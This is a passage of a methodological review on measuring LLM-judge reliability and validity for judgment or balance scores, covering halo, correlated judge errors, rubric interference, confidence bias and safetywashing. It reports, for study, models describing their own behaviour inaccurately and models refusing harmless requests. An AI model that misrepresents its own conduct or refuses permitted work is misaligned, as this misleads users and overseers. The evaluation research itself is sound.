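When Sunkavalli had LLM judges and two human raters mark the same traits in the same essays, no LLM judge showed more halo, the effect of a general impression on sub-scores, than the more halo-prone human. Earlier in the study, the LLM judges had seemed to show more halo than trained people, but that comparison used different essays and sub-scores for the two groups. The study treats the question as unresolved. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call roughly halved the halo among six cheaper judges, so an evaluator who wants separate marks for balance and foresight should probably do the same.

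### Generalizability theory

Differences in raters' severity, disagreement about particular essays and variation between repeated readings all make scores unreliable, but each needs a different remedy. An ordinary reliability figure combines every kind of error. With generalizability theory, researchers can estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in scores, then predict how reliable a different design would be. Cronbach, who had helped introduce construct validity in 1955, set out the theory with colleagues in 1972.

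Sunkavalli's study suits the method because every judge marked every Brazilian essay three times. The table shows each source's share of the variation and includes the small effects of essay topic in the rows they belong to.

| Source | Share of variation | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 60.2% | The judges as a group mark some essays higher than others |
| Judges | 16.7% | Some judges are more severe |
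| Judges and essays together | 15.3% | Judges disagree about which essays are better |
| Repetition | 7.8% | A judge changes its mark on another reading |

If the purpose is to rank the essays, severity does no harm, because each judge applies it to all of them. The reliability of the average mark from j judges who each read an essay r times is then

60.2 / (60.2 + 15.3/j + 7.8/(j × r))

If the level of the mark matters, as it does with a pass mark, the evaluator also has to add 16.7/j to the denominator.

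| Design | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for the level of marks |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one reading | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| One judge, ten readings | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Ten judges, one reading each | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Ten readings by one judge cost about as much as one reading by each of ten similarly priced judges but are far less useful, because they reduce only the smallest source of error.

A developer who compares chatbots has a similar choice between more prompts and more judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes that adding prompts doesn't reduce the error from a judge favouring a particular model. If an LLM judge scores one chatbot higher for its manner, asking 10,000 questions instead of 100 only measures that preference more precisely. Adding judges can reduce the error, provided they don't all share the same preference.

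That condition also applies to the 0.96 in the table. The calculation treats everything the judges agree on, 60.2% for essays, as true quality, but in the shared-cue model this share would include both wisdom and style. The human scores suggest how much this matters. The shares in the table imply that two judges' marks, each averaged over three readings, correlate at about 0.77, but such marks correlated with the human scores at only about 0.52. By the reasoning of the shared-cue model, using an unlimited panel of such judges would raise the correlation with human scores only to about 0.59.

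The judges' shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall, because the Brazilian scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, and errors in those scores also lower the correlation. On the American essays, trained raters correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.77, and the best LLM judges correlated with a trained rater at 0.51 to 0.69.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates the problem with simulated data, in which the true source of every mark is known. The simulated task was to rate how politely and appropriately 120 learners of English asked a professor for more time. Kishore made three LLM judges, but no human raters, favour longer requests. The average LLM mark still had a reliability of 0.93 across models and wordings of the instructions, correlated with the human average at 0.88, and met the usual standards for automated marking,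 so none of these checks revealed the preference for length.

Kishore detected length bias by subtracting the human marks from the LLM marks. The difference rose by 0.23 points on a six-point scale for each standard deviation of length. An evaluator can run the same check on a balance rubric, but she has to choose a cue to test, and she needs human marks that don't depend on that cue. Length may also be the wrong cue, since Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between the length of answers and the verdicts of their 21 judges.

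### Internal consistency with only one judge

Some evaluators have only one LLM judge and no human marks, so they report how strongly the rubric items correlate with one another. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested whether we can learn anything about the judge from this. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions from prepared sentences, so the correct mark on each of ten yes-or-no checklist items was known in advance. An answer about refrigerators, for example, might or might not mention an expansion valve. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked the answers.

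On the 180 answers with usable marks, the judge was wrong on 4.72% of items. The internal consistency of its marks, measured by a version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items, was 0.5223, and that of the correct marks was 0.5231. An evaluator who took 0.52 as a measure of the judge's quality would therefore have given a perfect judge the same poor rating.

The consistency statistic depends heavily on which answers the judge has to mark. It is high when some answers satisfy nearly every item and others almost none, because scores on the items then rise and fall together, and low when all the answers are about equally good. In simulations with a fixed error rate of 4.72%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the statistic from 0.01 to 0.68.

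Mistakes can even raise consistency. Haiku's errors clustered in particular questions and answers, and consistency was 0.52. If the errors had fallen at random, it would have dropped to about 0.47.

Zhu compared the judge, Haiku, with the correct marks and found that it was too lenient, which the consistency figure couldn't show. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. There are no correct marks of this kind for balance, but an evaluator can create some by editing replies, as in the sample network for balance.

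### How far diverse raters and adjudication help

Defenders of agreement can accept all this and answer that the raters were too alike. Suppose two raters in the shared-cue model respond to unrelated cues, one to polish and the other to a warm tone. Wisdom still accounts for 0.2 of the variance in each rater's marks, and the cue for 0.6. Wisdom is now the only influence their marks share, so the marks correlate at 0.20 instead of 0.80. But their average correlates with wisdom at 0.58, which is better than the 0.50 from an unlimited number of raters who all like polish. An evaluator who selected raters for agreement would reject this pair.

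The remedy works in principle, so it matters how different the available raters are. Researchers often express this as the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If n judges make errors with an average correlation of r, they provide as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on pairs of answers with a known better one. Each was right about 92% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.4, independent judges. Ten judges made from five smaller open models, each prompted in two different ways, were equivalent to about 3.5.

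*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority opinion of 100 people as the standard. Together the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree unanimously on a wrong answer. Human raters were more independent, equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 judges on three sets of questions.

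Treating raters' votes as independent when they are not can change a published result. When Hossain and colleagues counted every vote from ten open-model judges as independent evidence, one set of answers often looked significantly better than another. For one kind of question, a test that allowed for the dependence between votes did not confirm the difference in 28% of samples.

Diversity still has some value. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used LLM judges to check product descriptions, found that judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent ones, yet the panel did better than any single judge. Hossain and colleagues got the most independent information by combining leading models with small open ones. But the combined panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading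 models alone, because many of the added judges were weak.

Using human raters instead of models doesn't guarantee that agreement reflects quality. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared experts' ratings of summaries with those of two LLM judges and of crowd workers. On coherence, consistency and relevance, the LLM judges agreed with the experts much more than the typical crowd rating did. The median of several workers' ratings removes individual slips but keeps any misunderstanding that most of the workers share.

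Adjudication has a similar limit. Discussing disagreements forces raters to give reasons, and in the tutoring study it produced answers that both researchers could defend. But they discussed only the 29 cases on which they disagreed, so if both had made the same mistake in any of the other 71, they would have had no reason to review it. In the care-home example, adjudication would have covered only one reply and would not have corrected the preference for length. Evaluators can improve the method by also discussing a sample of the cases on which everyone agreed.

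Raters who differ in every other way may still use the same rubric. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) reports that giving LLM judges the same rubric structure was enough to restore 62% of their total agreement. If the rubric rewards the wrong thing, as the care-home rubric did, so will everyone who uses it. At least some of the raters should therefore mark the replies without it.

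### From tutoring, essays and checklists to wisdom

None of these studies measured wisdom, and some of their results apply to it more than others. The effect of base rates and the shared-cue derivation are arithmetic, so they apply to any quality. So does Zhu's main point that marks from one judge under one set of instructions aren't enough to separate the judge's errors from the nature of the answers.

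Differences in severity probably carry over too, because a rubric for balance gives raters at least as much freedom as an essay rubric in deciding what deserves a 4. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an LLM judge and 16 experts marked advice on business decisions, a field close to good judgment, on a scale from 1 to 5. On quality of justification, the judge ranked the advice much as the experts did on average (a correlation of 0.915), but its average mark was 3.30 and theirs was 4.45.

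The amount of shared error is harder to predict. The best evidence on how it changes with the quality being rated comes from *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), in which five LLM judges and three people rated the same 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Quality | Two LLM judges | Two people | An LLM judge and a person |
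|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the requirements of the task | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Contains no invented claims | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Uses acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

The judges came close to people on the task requirements, which a rater can check. On acceptable language, the judges agreed with one another as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed much less with people. Larger panels didn't close the gap. The researchers projected that an unlimited panel of such judges would correlate with the average of two people's marks at about 0.40, while a third person reached 0.43. On task requirements, a panel of two judges was enough to do better than the third person.

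Wisdom seems closer to acceptable language than to a list of requirements, so an evaluator should expect LLM judges to share more error on it than on a checklist. This is a guess based on three qualities, and the gap varied greatly between languages and almost disappeared in Telugu. Contreras's study of models' habits also suggests that agreement between humans and LLMs depends on which quality they rate. On single answers, their ratings correlated at 0.60 for how guarded a model was but only 0.14 for how deferential it was.

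Other studies are more encouraging. The LLM judges in the psychosis study by Reese and colleagues matched the human answers fairly closely, with an average kappa of 0.66. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual language test, the average scores of three LLM judges correlated at 0.78 with the average scores of three people, while individual people's scores correlated with each other at 0.71. In the managerial study, too, the judge matched the experts' average better than the experts matched one another.

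Comparisons of the last two kinds favour the LLM judges, because the average of several people's marks contains less random error than one person's marks and is easier to match. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, a judge's correlation with people on task requirements rose from 0.42 to 0.52 when it was compared with the average of three people instead of one person at a time. The people correlated with each other at 0.47, so using the average would have put the judges ahead of them, although a like-for-like comparison put the judges behind.

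With wisdom, it is also harder to say that judges are wrong when they all depart from human marks. There is a right answer about whether a pupil made a slip or misunderstood the idea, even if the transcript leaves some doubt. But if three LLM judges think a trial stay in the care home respects the father's wishes and two nurses disagree, the judges may share a bias or may hold a defensible view that the nurses reject. An evaluator can help settle this by choosing replies that separate the quality from a suspected cue. For example, she could pair short replies that weigh the father's wish against the danger of a fall with long, polished ones that only list both. If all the judges prefer the long replies, this is evidence of a shared error under any definition of balance that requires weighing.

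## Whether a judgment score can be told apart from style, other virtues and general ability

A developer that publishes a balance score implies that it adds information to existing scores for honesty, writing and reasoning. If all of these scores rank models in the same order, the balance score adds nothing, even if every rater agrees on it. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is the general check for such overlap, but an evaluator also needs to know where to expect it, how large it tends to be and what reduces it.

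### Several criteria and one impression

Suppose an LLM judge marks the reply to the daughter for balance, foresight and humility, which here means admitting what the model doesn't know. The judge may assess each quality separately, or it may give all three high marks because the reply seems good overall. Marking on overall impression would make the three marks correlate across replies, but so would separate assessment if models that have one of these virtues usually have the others. A strong correlation therefore doesn't show which way the judge is marking.

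*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined the overlap between judging criteria on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from chatbot users. Four LLM judges, all now out of date, compared each model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93. Some of this overlap could be real, since correct answers may well be more complete too. Correctness and style seem less likely to be so closely related, and the researchers report that the judges often confused the two.

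They also used a ratio that compares the overlap between criteria with the consistency within each:

ratio = average correlation between the two criteria / √(average correlation within the first × average correlation within the second)

If balance marks on different prompts correlate with one another at 0.50, foresight marks at 0.60, and balance marks with foresight marks at 0.45, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio is 0.45 / √(0.50 × 0.60), or 0.82. Researchers usually treat a ratio above 0.85 as a sign that two scores measure the same thing.

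In a second test, Feuer and colleagues checked whether the overall verdict followed from the five criteria. They predicted each verdict from the judge's marks on those criteria and calculated how much variation was left over, which ranged from 26% for GPT-4o-mini to about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without written reasoning. The leftover variation could be random error or a preference that isn't in the rubric. Some of it may be legitimate, because the judges had instructions to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject, and a formula with fixed weights can't fully capture that.

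Sunkavalli found that marking each criterion in a separate call roughly halved halo in essay marks. In Feuer and colleagues' study, separate calls changed the scores considerably but left the ranking of models much the same, perhaps because a judge can form the same impression on every call.

An evaluator can find out how much of the overlap between two scores comes from the judge by damaging one quality at a time. She could take 200 replies and delete only the sentences that admit uncertainty. If the average humility mark falls by 1.5 points and the balance mark by 0.1, the judge can tell the two qualities apart, even if their marks correlate strongly in ordinary replies. If the balance mark falls by 1.2 points, most of that drop is a halo effect from the lost humility. A small drop in balance would be reasonable, since a reply that ignores missing facts may give some considerations the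 wrong weight.

### Marks that depend on the rest of the rubric

A judge's mark on one criterion can change when the evaluator adds, removes or reorders the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. The researchers had several open models mark each criterion alone and then mark the whole rubric in one pass. The table shows how often the two methods gave the same result with Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested.

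| Test | Criteria per answer, on average | Same mark on a criterion | Same marks on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice, met or not met) | 11.5 | 88.7% | 36% |
| ResearchQA (scientific questions, 0 to 4) | 7.5 | 72.0% | 25% |
| FLASK (general instructions, 1 to 5) | 3 | 70.1% | 41% |

Random variation explains little of this, because the models gave the same mark at least 98% of the time when they repeated an evaluation unchanged. The 36% for HealthBench reflects frequent but scattered shifts, and it makes the marks look less stable than they are. The researchers used at most ten criteria per answer, and if each of ten marks has an 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten will do so only 30% of the time.

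Longer rubrics made the problem worse. On ResearchQA, the average shift in Qwen3-32B's marks grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Adding criteria from unrelated conversations, which should have made no difference, changed at least one mark for 80% of answers.

Interference can push marks apart, unlike halo, which pulls them together. In one example, a model gave an answer 3 for comprehension and 3 for factual support when it marked them separately, but 4 and 2 when it marked them together. A low correlation between balance and foresight scores therefore does not prove that a judge can tell the two apart, because the judge may exaggerate the contrast when it sees both criteria.

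The researchers propose training the judge so that the marks it gives when it assesses all the criteria together match those it gives when it assesses each one separately. This raised the share of ResearchQA answers with identical marks from 25% to 42% for Qwen3-32B, but on HealthBench the share stayed at 36%. The method also assumes that separate marks are better. Yet for the two smallest models, joint marks agreed with those of GPT-4.1, a stronger judge, more often than separate marks did (77.3% against 72.9% for one model, 72.6% against 70.2% for the other). Separate marking protects a balance score from changes elsewhere in the rubric, but it may deprive the judge of useful context. A developer that marks all the criteria together should at least keep them and their order fixed, and mark its older models again whenever it adds a criterion.

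### The precedent of assessment centres

Employers have had a similar problem when assessing people. In an assessment centre, candidates for a job or promotion spend a day or more on exercises such as a group discussion, a mock meeting with a difficult employee and a pile of memos to deal with. Trained assessors rate them on qualities such as leadership, planning and judgment, often after each exercise. If the ratings measure those qualities, a candidate's judgment rating for the discussion should be similar to their judgment rating for the memos.

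Sackett and Dreher (1982), in *Constructs and Assessment Center Dimensions*, analysed ratings from three organisations and found that ratings of different qualities in the same exercise correlated more strongly than ratings of the same quality in different exercises. In two of the organisations, ratings of the same quality in different exercises were almost unrelated. Many later studies also found that ratings grouped by exercise.

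Psychologists have defended assessment centres in two main ways. Charles Lance and others argued that people do behave differently from one exercise to another, so someone may lead a discussion well and handle a complaint badly. The grouping of ratings by exercise would then reflect actual performance instead of a fault in the ratings, although "leadership" would still be a misleading name for the score. Kuncel and Sackett (2014) pointed out that employers seldom use the rating from one exercise. They combine ratings from several, which reduces the effect of each particular exercise. But much of what remains is a general level of performance common to all the qualities.

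Both defences apply to AI, with prompts in place of exercises. Suppose that the variation in an LLM judge's marks for balance and foresight has four sources:

- 10% comes from the named quality and is the same on every prompt.
- 20% comes from a general impression of the model, which affects both qualities on every prompt.
- 50% comes from how well the model handled the particular prompt, which affects both qualities on that prompt.
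- 20% is random error.

On a single prompt, balance and foresight marks correlate at 0.70 (0.20 + 0.50), while balance marks on two different prompts correlate at only 0.30 (0.10 + 0.20), which is the assessment-centre pattern. Averaging over 100 prompts almost eliminates the variation specific to individual prompts and raises the balance score's reliability to 0.98. Yet the balance score still correlates with the foresight score at 0.67, because the general impression doesn't average out. More prompts make each score more reliable, but they can't make balance and foresight distinct if the judge doesn't separate them or if the two qualities vary together across models.

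Scores for different virtues can sometimes be told apart. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor fitted poorly and explained 47% of the variation between models, while three factors, which the researchers called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation 0.01), so a model that refuses dangerous requests is not especially likely to be truthful. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

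However, the three factors also match how the benchmarks were scored. Language models graded all four tests in the refusal group, other trained scoring programs graded both tests in the truthfulness group, and a search for set phrases graded both in the contextual-harm group. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so its place in the truthfulness group is easier to explain by scoring method than by content. Regrading all the answers with the same language model would help show whether the groups reflect the models' virtues or how the answers were graded.

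### Confidence, hedging and other matters of style

To separate style from quality, an experimenter has to change an answer's wording but keep its substance. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues did this in *Style over Substance?* (2026) with 504 research papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident version and a hedged version of each paper, with instructions to preserve the claims, evidence and length. The confident versions had 0.8 hedging expressions per thousand words, the originals 1.5 and the hedged versions 13.6. Six LLM reviewers then scored every version from 1 to 10, seeing only one version at a time.

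| LLM reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Average scores, confident and hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 and 4.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 and 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 and 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2 and 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 and 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 and 5.3 |

All six preferred the confident versions. The average differences are modest, but they can decide whether a paper near the threshold is accepted. With a pass mark of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version but not the hedged one for 21.0% of papers, and did the opposite for 2.8%.

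The reviewers mainly penalised hedging. All six scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. In a further test with three of the reviewers, adding hedges to the confident papers lowered scores in every case, while removing emphatic words had a smaller effect.

The preference didn't extend to every feature of style. When Claude rewrote the same papers in English typical of native or non-native writers, without introducing mistakes, no reviewer showed a significant preference for either version. The experiment could have detected a preference, because when the researchers told three of the reviewers to give substantial weight to style and presentation, all three clearly favoured the native versions.

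Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest relative preference for confidence, but it also agreed best with human reviewers on the original papers (0.882, compared with 0.835 between the human reviewers themselves). An evaluator who chose a judge by its agreement with people would therefore have chosen the one with the strongest preference. Combining all six reviewers in a panel wouldn't remove the preference, because they all share it.

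These were scientific papers, and the effect on ratings of advice may be larger or smaller. But hedging is a particular problem for a judgment score because admitting uncertainty is something the evaluator wants to reward. "It might perhaps be worth considering a trial stay" adds hesitation without information. The daughter can learn what is uncertain and why it matters from "If a new medicine caused the falls, he may be safe at home once the doctor changes it." An experiment on style should vary the first kind of sentence and keep the second kind unchanged.

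*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether LLM judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. It counts deleting a hedge that the evidence requires as a change of substance, whereas Macharla Vasu and colleagues treat such changes as style. Yet one of Macharla Vasu and colleagues' own examples changes the substance. In the original sentence, papers in different styles "also differ" in quality, and in the confident version they "invariably differ". That is a stronger claim with no new evidence, so a good reviewer would, if anything, lower the score. Rewrites that overstate claims in this way make the preference for confidence more worrying.

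Chen and colleagues tested judges with edits that should change their verdicts and edits that shouldn't. Human annotators decided which edits changed the strength or scope of a claim. Across seven judges, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. The judges were better at detecting when a claim had become broader than when it had become more certain. A judge can therefore pass the usual tests for style bias because its verdict seldom changes after any kind of edit.

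Human preferences don't provide a style-free standard either. Chen and colleagues built a predictor that saw only surface features of the answers, and it matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, compared with about half for a coin toss. A judge could therefore match many of the votes without assessing substance, though this doesn't prove that people voted on appearance, because better answers may also look different. Simple controls can also backfire. RewardBench, another test set, kept preferred answers no longer than rejected ones, and as a result the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs.

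### How much of a score is general ability

A balance score may largely reflect a model's general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised this problem for AI safety in *Safetywashing*. If scores on a benchmark labelled a safety test rise with general ability, a company can present ordinary progress as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

Researchers tested 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They scored each model's ability using the weighted total of its results that varied most between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then correlated it with benchmarks that developers were using to measure alignment with human preferences. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous chatbots. The ability benchmarks correlated with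 one another at 0.68 on average, so MT-Bench looked much like another ability test. The amount of computation used in training predicted both scores about equally well.

These models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about today's models. The method is still useful but, as Ren and colleagues warn, a low correlation with ability doesn't establish a benchmark's quality. Random numbers, for example, would have no correlation with ability.

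Kearns, who found that capabilities extracted from benchmark scores often reflected model size, built what he calls a structured capabilities model to separate the two. Ordinary factor analysis explains test scores by a few underlying capabilities plus error. Kearns adds size as a separate influence:

score = weight × capability + error

capability = effect of size × log(size) + the part that size doesn't explain

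The logarithm means that growing from 1 to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) has the same effect as growing from 10 to 100 billion. Before fitting the equations, Kearns also transforms the scores to account for lucky guesses and for scores levelling off near the top of the scale.

He fitted the model to the results of 4,395 openly available language models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions, with tasks such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects that people swap. After allowing for complexity, it fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted results on tests left out of the analysis more accurately than a method based on scaling laws, which forecast a language model's performance from its size and training.

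Applied to judgment, the method would test whether balance scores still correlate among models of the same size. But size is only a rough proxy for ability. Kearns cites an earlier study of 591 models in which one general factor explained 65.6% of the variation in test results, and size explained only a quarter of the variation in that factor. A recent small model can outperform an old large one, and companies often keep the size of their best models secret. Evaluators who want to control for ability should therefore measure it with tests as well as by size.

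### What a single benchmark can contain

A benchmark's average can combine prompts that measure different things. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in September 2026, looks for such mixtures one prompt at a time. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. In the version with two abilities, the chance of passing depends on

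a × first ability + b × second ability − difficulty

where a and b show how much the question depends on each ability. A standard S-shaped curve turns the result into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50% and 2 becomes 88%. Suppose two models reason equally well but one is a unit higher on safety. On a prompt with a = 2 for safety and b = 0 for reasoning, their chances of passing might be 88% and 50%. On a prompt with a = 0 and b = 2, their chances would be equal, and the prompt would reveal nothing about safety whatever the benchmark's name.

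Ai2 analysed 100 models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. It didn't tell the program what each benchmark was for, and the program found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. Most benchmarks behaved as their names suggested, but several contained a mixture:

- WildJailbreak contains harmful prompts in disguise and harmless prompts that a model should answer. The harmful ones mostly reflected safety, while the harmless ones mostly reflected reasoning.
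- BBQ tests for social stereotypes, but its scores followed reasoning much more closely than safety. A model has to keep track of who did what before it can avoid a stereotyped conclusion.
- WMDP tests dangerous knowledge and gives credit for not supplying it. Models that reasoned better scored lower, so a weak model can look safe because it is ignorant.
- In HarmBench, ordinary harmful requests reflected safety, but requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics did so much less.

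A balance test could easily contain similar mixtures. If the daughter's message included three pensions and the care home's fee schedule, a model might neglect the father's wishes because it had lost track of the money. A prompt like that would partly measure arithmetic. The evaluator could keep it as a test of useful advice, but she shouldn't attribute a low mark to poor balance alone.

The two dimensions partly reflect Ai2's choice of benchmarks. It used six reasoning benchmarks and ten from a safety suite but no test of wisdom, so the analysis can't show whether wisdom would have formed a third dimension. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) raises a more general concern, which is that standard versions of the method were developed for many people answering relatively few questions. AI benchmarks have few models and thousands of questions,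 and the models' abilities often cluster.

### What should remain once ability is accounted for

Defenders of a judgment score can reply that wisdom ought to rise with ability. A model that can't work out what the father wants, or how two falls affect his risk of a third, can't weigh them well. They are right that a high correlation with ability doesn't show that a balance score is invalid, but the correlation does weaken some claims based on the score. A developer can truthfully say that its new model gives more balanced advice even if the whole improvement comes from better reasoning. But if it credits special training in judgment, it has to show a larger improvement than the gain in ability alone would produce.

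The evaluator can begin by calculating how much of the variation in the score remains after accounting for general ability and random error. Suppose a balance score has a reliability of 0.80 across models and correlates with ability at 0.80. Ability then accounts for 64% of the variation (0.80 squared) and random error for 20%. The remaining 16% is consistent and unrelated to ability. If the correlation with ability were 0.89, the remainder would be about 1%, so the balance score would be little more than a noisy ability test.

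The 16% might still come from eloquence or confidence. To find out whether it reflects balance, the evaluator needs a second measure that uses another method, such as the paired prompts in which the daughter and her brother each ask for advice. She can then calculate the correlation that remains between the two balance measures after removing what each shares with ability:

remaining r = (r between the balance measures − r₁ × r₂) / √((1 − r₁²) × (1 − r₂²))

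Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two measures with ability. The table shows two invented cases.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge's balance score with ability | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Paired-prompt balance score with ability | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The two balance scores with each other | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| The two balance scores after removing ability | 0 | 0.46 |

The LLM judge's score has the same high correlation with ability in both cases. In case A, ability fully explains the correlation between the two balance measures. In case B, models that do better on one measure than their ability predicts also tend to do so on the other. Someone defending the score as a measure of more than ability needs evidence like that in case B, and it would be stronger if the evaluator also removed the effects of length and confidence.

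The calculation can mislead if the ability score is unreliable. Suppose the two balance measures share nothing except ability, and the ability score has a reliability of 0.80. The correlations with ability in the table would then understate the true ones, and the balance measures would correlate with each other at 0.60. The formula would give a remaining correlation of 0.25 when it should be zero. A broad set of ability tests reduces this error. The estimate is also imprecise when there are few models. Even with 25 independent models, the 95% interval around the 0.46 in case B runs from 0.07 to 0.73.

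Evaluators can learn more from the same models by analysing individual prompts. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) does this with HarmBench. It hides a fifth of the models' responses, fits one statistical model with a single underlying scale and others with several, and checks which predicts the hidden responses best. It repeats this five times with different responses hidden. An evaluator could use the same design on a mix of judgment and reasoning prompts to test whether a second scale improves the predictions. If it doesn't, those prompts provide no evidence that judgment is separate from reasoning. Even if it does, the evaluator still has to find out what the second scale measures, since it could be a tendency to hedge.

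She can investigate that by choosing models with nearly equal ability scores but very different balance scores, say 2.9 and 4.1. An editor who doesn't know the scores rewrites the models' replies to the same length and tone, keeping the considerations and the recommendation unchanged. Geriatric nurses then mark the rewritten replies without the rubric. If the gap largely disappears, the original scores probably reflected style. If the gap remains, and the model with the higher score also gives more consistent advice to the daughter and her brother, neither ability nor writing is likely to explain it.

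## Whether scores predict behaviour and the results of decisions

A family that chooses a chatbot for its high balance score expects balanced advice in its own conversations and hopes that decisions based on that advice will turn out well. To check whether the score predicts either result, an evaluator needs a criterion, which is an outcome outside the test that a valid score should predict. Researchers have compared some scores for language models with the models' behaviour, but none of the studies described here followed up people who acted on a model's advice.

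### Self-descriptions and actual behaviour

Contreras tested whether language models behave as they describe themselves. Earlier studies had found a poor match, but they used personality questionnaires written for people, which might have caused the mismatch. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about habits that vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests. The items were 240 statements that a model rated from 1 to 5 and 60 scenarios with four possible responses. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

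The answers to the 240 statements fell into five groups, and Contreras kept the 100 statements that fitted these groups most clearly. The scales had high internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93 to 0.97, and a model's scores hardly changed between the first 15 runs and the last 15.

Contreras observed behaviour by giving each model 20 everyday requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 answers. Three LLM judges rated the answers on the same five qualities, excluding those from their own companies' models, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 answers. The table shows the correlations across models.

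| Quality | Self-description and people | Self-description and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgment) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, quick to refuse) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds caveats and offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
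| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Ratings from people and LLM judges showed many of the same differences between models, but the models' self-descriptions hardly reflected them. Guardedness is the clearest case, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The mismatch also appeared in a measure that didn't rely on raters, as self-described verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote.

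Models' self-descriptions of responsiveness matched LLM judges' ratings much better than they matched people's. An evaluator who had checked the questionnaire only against LLM judges would have found good support for it. Contreras suggests that models may learn a shared idea in training of what a helpful assistant sounds like, and apply it both when they describe themselves and when they rate others. The match remained after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks.

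With only 25 models, this result is uncertain. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is only just significant (p = 0.04), and would not be after correcting for testing five qualities. If one underlying quality produced all three sets of scores, self-descriptions should correlate with people's ratings at 0.3 or more. The observed 0.18 is too close to 0.3 to rule out this possibility. The low average of 0.09 is better established, with a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.18. The interval for a single quality is much wider, and Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

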